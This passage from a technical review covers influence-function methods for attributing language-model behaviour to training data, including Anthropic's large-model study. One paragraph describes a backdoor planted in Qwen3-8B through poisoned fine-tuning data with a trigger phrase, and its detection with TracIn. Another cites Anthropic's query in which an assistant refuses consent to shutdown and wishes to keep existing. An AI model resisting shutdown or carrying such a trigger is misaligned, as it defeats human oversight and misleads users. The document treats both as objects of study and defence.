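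A distribution can also change without its average moving much. In a toy regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one example barely shifted the average prediction but made the predictions far more variable. On MNIST, they used influence functions to pick examples whose removal would reduce the variation between runs, and the variation did fall when they retrained without those examples.

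They also proved a link between the formula and unrolled differentiation, which finds a model's sensitivity to an example by differentiating through every step of training. As training continues, this sensitivity approaches the influence formula plus a component along flat directions. The proof doesn't require convexity, but it assumes that the learning rate shrinks, that training settles into a local minimum, and that the curvature in each direction is either zero or safely above it. In a small regression network, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Training of large networks often stops well before such a minimum, and most of their curvature is close to zero.

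### Differentiating through training

If training stops early, the influence formula may be a poor substitute for the derivative taken through the training process. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, computed that derivative exactly. They fixed the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the trained model depends only on the weights given to the training examples. This removes the noise from random training, and the counterfactual becomes the same run repeated without the example.

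Each training step can be written as $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$, where $s_t$ contains the parameters and the optimiser's other variables, and $w$ lists the example weights. MAGIC computes the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final state $s_T$, then works backwards through training. At each step, it computes how the weights used there affected the test loss, adds this to a running total for each training example, and converts the gradient with respect to $s_{t+1}$ into one with respect to $s_t$. After it has processed the first step, the totals are the examples' influences.

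For the ten numbers, with the parameter itself as the output, the first step contributes 0.6, which the second step halves to 0.3 by pulling the parameter towards the mean. The second step adds its own contribution of 0.525, for a total of 0.825. The predicted change in the parameter from deleting the 12 is therefore −0.825. The actual change is −0.855, and the usual formula gives −0.975.

Ilyas and Engstrom scored the method with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Computing it requires retraining the model many times, each time without a random subset of the training data. For each subset, the predicted loss on a test example is the original loss minus the summed influences of the dropped examples. The score for that test example is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses across the retrained models, and the reported LDS is the average over test examples.

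MAGIC scored 0.96 on a ResNet-9 with 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 removed, while the best earlier method scored 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance. They included EK-FAC, the approximation used in Anthropic's study of large language models. MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss changes, whereas the earlier methods were wrong by orders of magnitude.

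These scores are strong evidence that a first-order estimate can predict the effect of removing data from a deep network, but weaker evidence about why the older methods fail. The test measured the effect on one fixed training run, which is what MAGIC estimates. The baselines instead estimate the effect on the average run or something like the PBRF. Some of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 may therefore exist because the baselines estimate a different quantity from the one tested.

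MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test example, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The older methods need far more computation for one test example, but little more for each additional one. MAGIC also becomes less accurate as more data is removed, with a visible decline at 20 per cent of the data. It requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in the example weights changes the derivative only slightly, and many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom could often fix this by altering the procedure or by treating the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, though the second fix leaves out the influence of data used in those steps.

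### Longer training runs

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. In an 86-million-parameter model, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. Over 30,518 steps this compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, the kind of exponential growth that Schioppa and colleagues warned of. Ordinary 32-bit numbers cannot exceed about $10^{38}$, and nearly 45 per cent of the scores overflowed.

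Limiting the size of the gradient during the backward pass prevented the overflow, but the resulting scores had an LDS of only 0.22 and 0.17 on two training runs. Each LDS was measured with 12 retrained models, which is too few to distinguish a weak correlation from none but enough to rule out an LDS close to 0.96. Limiting the gradient also means that the scores are no longer the exact derivative, so their low LDS does not show how well the exact derivative would have done.

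The estimates were much more accurate for short stretches of training. In a 152-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues tested attribution on four windows of 100 steps each, retraining on 48 subsets per window. The median LDS was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the one where the model was just starting to solve the held-out problems. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks of text per step, the score was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Larger batches helped, but the experiments did not fully separate the effects of batch size and window length.

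The rankings were also specific to each run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings of the same blocks of text correlated at 0.09 or less. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds would give predictions for the average run. But if scores from two runs correlate at 0.05, it takes about 19 runs for half of the variation in the averaged scores to reflect what the runs have in common.

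Results were more consistent for broad categories of data than for individual blocks. Worked arithmetic examples were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. With all of them deleted, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Part of this difference probably arose because the test problems shared the format of the worked examples. But an individual block can have a real and predictable effect in one run that is of little use for predicting its effect in the next.

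### Separating the question from the approximation

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two kinds of disagreement separately. They define an influence question by the behaviour measured, the change made to the training data, and the process that turns this change into a new model. Two methods that differ on any of these can rank examples differently even if both are exact.

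They showed this with logistic regression on small images of clothing, where the optimum is unique and they could compute the answers accurately. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Rankings of examples by the effect of one gradient step and by the effect of full re-optimisation had a tau of 0.04. Measuring the model's raw score for the correct class instead of its loss gave 0.41. When they held the question fixed, the remaining disagreement was approximation error, which grew with the size of the change. A low correlation between an estimate and a retraining result can therefore arise without any approximation error, even in a model where influence functions work well.

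The causes were harder to separate in a neural network. In the logistic regression, removing an example and slightly increasing its weight gave nearly the same ranking, as expected. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the two rankings were unrelated. Li and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the two questions, but if the network responded smoothly to the data, the rankings should agree for small changes. Unstable re-optimisation seems at least as likely a cause.

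The choice of question also affected how well influence estimates found poisoned data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on data that included 500 poisoned examples, which taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in certain contexts. They searched for these examples with TracIn, which adds up the products of training and test gradients over saved checkpoints. On a detection score where random guessing gets about 0.1 and perfect detection gets 1, TracIn scored 0.48 when it measured the loss on the whole response and 0.87 when it measured only the score of the wrong answer. Removing the top tenth of the examples ranked by the second measure and retraining cut the attack's success rate from 81 to 5 per cent.

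## Anthropic's study of large language models and later tests of the method

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They cite the 2021 ICLR paper by Basu and colleagues and accept that the estimates match the results of retraining poorly in neural networks. They instead estimated the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which measures a training example's effect while the model is kept close to its current predictions and parameters.

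Grosse and colleagues used the method because a model's output does not show how the model produced it. When a language model outputs a plea not to be shut down, it might be repeating a passage from its training text or combining what it learned from many passages. To tell these apart, they took a prompt and the model's answer as a query and estimated how much each training sequence raised the log-probability of that answer.

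### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

Until then, the largest networks analysed with influence functions had 300 million parameters. Iterative solvers such as LiSSA have to start again for every query. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead builds an approximate Gauss-Newton Hessian once per model, in a form that is cheap to invert:

1. Ignore the interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix, $G_\ell$, for each layer.
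2. Approximate each block by two small matrices. The gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs $a$ (its activations) and the gradient $g$ with respect to its outputs. The block is therefore the average of $aa^{\top}\otimes gg^{\top}$, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. EK-FAC starts by replacing this average with $A\otimes S$, where $A$ is the average of $aa^{\top}$ and $S$ the average of $gg^{\top}$.
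3. Compute the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, the directions in which each matrix only stretches or shrinks a vector. If $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ hold these eigenvectors, then $Q=Q_A\otimes Q_S$ holds the eigenvectors of $A\otimes S$.
4. Refit the eigenvalues, which are the amounts of curvature in these directions. Each new eigenvalue is the average squared gradient along its direction, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ collects them.
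5. Add damping $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. Grosse and colleagues used a tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue.
6. To multiply a vector $v$ by the inverse, rotate it into these directions, divide each component by its damped eigenvalue and rotate back:

$$(G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}v \approx Q\,(\Lambda+\lambda I)^{-1}Q^{\top}v.$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have a million each. The gradients used to fit the matrices are computed with labels sampled from the model's predictions, because the average outer product of these gradients equals the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

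An older method, K-FAC, skips the refitting, which can make its curvature estimate wrong. For example, in a layer with one input and one output, $a$ and $g$ might each equal 2 for half of the examples and 0 for the rest. K-FAC multiplies the average squares of $a$ and $g$, which are both 2, and gets a curvature of 4. The true value is 8 if $a$ and $g$ are nonzero for the same examples, and 0 if they are never nonzero together. Refitting gives the right answer in both cases. In larger layers, it corrects only the amount of curvature in each direction, so errors in the directions themselves remain.

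In a language model, the gradient for a sequence is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words). Grosse and colleagues fitted $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, but used the exact sums when refitting the eigenvalues. They also split $A$ and $S$ into two blocks each to save memory in the 52-billion-parameter model.

### Searching the training text

Even with fast inversion, the method had to compute a gradient for every training sequence. Searching all the pretraining text would take as much computation as pretraining the model, and a naive search would repeat this for each query.

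As one remedy, Grosse and colleagues used TF-IDF filtering, a keyword search that favours sequences sharing rare words with the query, and then computed influence only for the top 10,000 sequences. This is fast, but it can miss the most interesting cases, where the model generalises from text that shares few words with the query.

The other remedy, query batching, computes each training gradient once and compares it with many queries. Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory, with negligible error in the influence scores. For most of their experiments, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered 512-token sequences, or about 5 billion tokens.

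### What the validation tested

Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the PBRF on small networks trained on regression and image data, and on a language model with 810 million parameters. For each small network, they used 500 random training examples and averaged the correlations over ten test examples. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both were more accurate than a product of gradients, which leaves out the curvature.

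They did not check the estimates against leave-one-out retraining because it would have taken too much computation. They also argue, following Bae and colleagues, that influence functions approximate something else. Their validation supports using EK-FAC in place of LiSSA, but it covers only the smallest of their four language models and does not show that removing the top-ranked text would change the model's answer. In Ilyas and Engstrom's later test on a fine-tuned model, EK-FAC predicted the effects of removing data no better than chance.

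### What the influence scores looked like

Influence was concentrated, but no single sequence accounted for an answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences contributed between 12 and 52 per cent of the positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this a crude measure because it leaves out negative influence. For most queries, the upper tail of the scores roughly followed a power law, so very large scores were rare but much more common than in a bell curve.

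An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries the Anthropic researchers plotted. They concluded that these answers came from the combined effect of many sequences. As a check, they ran queries that each contained one of six famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address, and the top results always contained the same passage. The method can therefore find obvious copies, though a keyword search would find them too.

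The top results became more abstract as the models grew. In the "shutdown" query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being switched off and says it would like to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but were about subjects like the Church of England in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

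Grosse and colleagues took this as evidence that the assistant was imitating characters and themes from its training text. They considered it only weak evidence against more sophisticated planning, because planning learned from many examples might leave no single sequence near the top of the ranking.

The relevance of these passages suggests that they influenced the model, but nobody tested this by removing them and retraining it. Grosse and colleagues usually left out sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They do not know whether such results are errors, and leaving them out makes the displayed examples look better than the raw ranking. Crowdworkers who summarised the top sequences for seven queries found most of them relevant.

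The scores were also surprisingly sensitive to word order. Grosse and colleagues invented the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured the influence of made-up training sentences on a query that ended with his name. Sentences that put the office before the name had high influence even when reworded. When the name came first, influence fell sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

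Translation showed a similar pattern. Grosse and colleagues report that putting the Mandarin first in training sequences reduced their influence on an English-to-Mandarin query by at least a factor of ten, although in the printed example it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030. They suggest that a model uses its lower layers to represent words it has already read and its upper layers to predict the next ones, so learning a name in one role does not update it in the other. They add that the experiment tested the influence formula and not training itself, which might generalise across word order in ways the formula misses.

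The researchers list further limits of their study. They analysed pretrained models, although the answers they studied came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. They included only the parameters of the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and left out the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. Because they searched only part of the training text, they probably missed some sequences with more influence than those they found. They also left open how well the PBRF captures training, and expected it to miss large reorganisations inside a network.

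### Does a more accurate curvature help?

EK-FAC simplifies the curvature in several ways, so a better approximation might remove part of its error. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small networks that classify 8-by-8-pixel images of digits. It scored each approximation by LDS, the rank correlation between the predicted effects and the results of retraining. Each setting took about 5,000 retrainings, with 50 random seeds to average out noise.

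More accurate curvature generally gave better scores. The exact Hessian was best or roughly tied for best, followed in order by the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of it that ignores links between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The differences shrank as training approached convergence and were larger in deeper networks.

According to the abstract, K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues cause most of the loss in attribution quality, but the detailed results do not support this. Replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC accounted for 18 to 46 per cent of the total drop in LDS, depending on the setting. In an eight-layer network trained for 10 epochs, switching from the exact Hessian to the Gauss-Newton Hessian accounted for 72 per cent of the drop but less than 4 per cent of the approximation error. After 1,000 epochs, that switch accounted for 5 per cent of the drop, while ignoring the links between layers accounted for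 47 per cent.

The early result matters for Anthropic's approach because the Gauss-Newton Hessian is the exact curvature of the PBRF's prediction term. Even an exact solution for the PBRF would not recover what is lost by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Training of large language models usually stops well before convergence, so a similar loss might occur in them, but results from networks with 16 units per layer are weak evidence about such large models.

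### Extending the method to fine-tuned models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, addressed the restriction to pretrained models. They treat fine-tuning as if it included a penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$ for moving away from the pretrained parameters $\theta_{\text{pt}}$. Up to a constant factor, the influence of a pretraining example $z$ on a measurement $m$ of the fine-tuned model is then

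$$\nabla m(\theta_{\text{ft}})^{\top}\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{\text{pt}}),$$

where $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the fine-tuned parameters and $H_{\text{pt}}$ and $H_{\text{ft}}$ are the Hessians of the two training stages. From right to left, the formula estimates how the example moves the pretrained parameters, how much of that movement survives fine-tuning, and how the remainder affects the output. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a direction in which the fine-tuning loss has a curvature of 0.9 keeps only a tenth of the original movement, while a flat direction keeps all of it.

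Bao and colleagues approximated both Hessians with EK-FAC and applied the method to dolly-v2-3b, a public model fine-tuned to follow instructions. It did better than the single-stage formula on their own benchmark for tracing facts to training text. They also found that the MLP parameters contributed proportionally more to influence than the attention parameters, which gives some support to Anthropic's decision to use only MLP parameters. But the formula assumes a penalty that was not part of the actual fine-tuning. How well it describes the real process depends on the choice of $\alpha$ and on fine-tuning having changed the parameters only a little.

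### Finding text that supports a fact

If influence scores identify the text that taught a model a fact, sentences stating the fact should rank highly. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier tests with discouraging results. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients. TrackStar was worse than BM25, a standard keyword search, at finding text that states a fact.

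These results are hard to interpret without retraining. A model may have learned a fact partly from text that never states it, and a keyword search can find a sentence that had little effect on the model. Low retrieval scores could therefore mean either that the influence estimates are wrong or that the model learned the fact mainly from text other than the expected text.

### Removing the text and retraining

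To separate these possibilities, Sindlinger and colleagues first checked that a model's ability depended on particular text. They trained a second model without the sentences that had a chosen property and kept the test questions that only the original model answered correctly. They then ranked training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

Their models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with up to 356 million parameters and 5.6 billion training tokens. The properties were four features of English grammar and a set of facts about the world. For grammar, the model had to give a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical wrong one, such as "The boy hurt himself" over "The boy hurt herself". They ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the wrong one.

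They compared three methods. GradSim uses the similarity of gradients without curvature, while TrackStar and K-FAC each add an approximation of the curvature. The table shows the results for the largest model, with chance accuracy at 50 per cent. Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation or a question.

| Grammatical feature | Accuracy with / without the text (%) | GradSim: hits in top ten (%) | TrackStar: hits in top ten (%) | K-FAC: hits in top ten (%) |
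|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("himself") | 75.0 / 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 / 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "There are few cars" | 98.1 / 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7 / 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC did best on all four features, so modelling the curvature helped here as it did for Hong and colleagues. But refitting the eigenvalues made little difference. In a smaller comparison, EK-FAC, which does this, averaged 56.1 per cent and K-FAC 55.9 per cent.

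BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives, roughly matched K-FAC on the "which" questions and did worse on the other two. Its perfect score means little, because Sindlinger and colleagues identified reflexives by their spelling and the paired sentences differed only in the reflexive. The "which" result probably understates K-FAC. The filter caught 62 per cent of the genuine examples in a hand-checked sample, so even a method that returned only genuine examples might have scored about 62.

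Many of the apparent misses were related to the feature. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn to match a pronoun to its subject. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, tested this idea on 15 grammatical features. Removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the feature reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random. This is direct evidence that influence scores can identify text that affects a model's accuracy even when a search for the feature would miss it.

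### Why the results for facts were weaker

Facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" were harder to trace. The best method, TrackStar, reached 35 per cent for the model trained on general text and 26 per cent for one trained on Wikipedia, and K-FAC did almost as well. Random selection would have done far worse, since all the sentences removed for facts made up only about 1 per cent of either corpus. BM25 again did worse than the best influence method, but it was at a disadvantage because the ranking subtracted the score for a wrong answer. This cancelled the words that the two sentences shared and left BM25 matching mainly the name of the right answer.

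Removing the text also had little effect on the models' knowledge. Accuracy on facts with enough supporting text fell from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent for general text and from 20.5 to 17.3 for Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia experiment, the second model lost 261 facts that the first knew, but gained 158 that the first got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers, but they trained with only one seed, so ordinary variation between training runs could also explain them. If chance causes about as many losses as gains, more than half of the 261 facts may have been lost by chance, and we would not expect influence scores to trace those facts to the removed text.

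The scoring was also strict. Among K-FAC's top ten sentences for Wikipedia, 19 per cent mentioned both parts of the fact and 66 per cent mentioned only one. Only sentences that mentioned both counted as hits, although the experiment had also removed sentences that mentioned just one part if that name was rare enough. Some sentences scored as misses may therefore have been among the text the model learned from. Other misses look like real errors. About 22 per cent of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to rescaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text too much weight.

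### How far this applies to Anthropic's study

Anthropic's queries had no matched wrong answer whose score could be subtracted. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked text by its influence on the correct sentence alone, the results changed little for facts and two of the grammatical features but were much worse for reflexives and negative polarity items. For a long answer like the one in the shutdown query, a high score could reflect the answer's style or vocabulary instead of the refusal to be switched off.

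The implementations also differ. Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the training gradients and rescaled them, whereas Grosse and colleagues compressed only the query gradients. In a comparison on 16 queries per grammatical feature, rankings from the query-batching approach correlated with the others at only 0.20 to 0.75, though its share of hits was at most 6 percentage points below the best. The largest model in the 2026 study was also less than half the size of Anthropic's smallest, for which Grosse and colleagues had found mostly superficial word matches.
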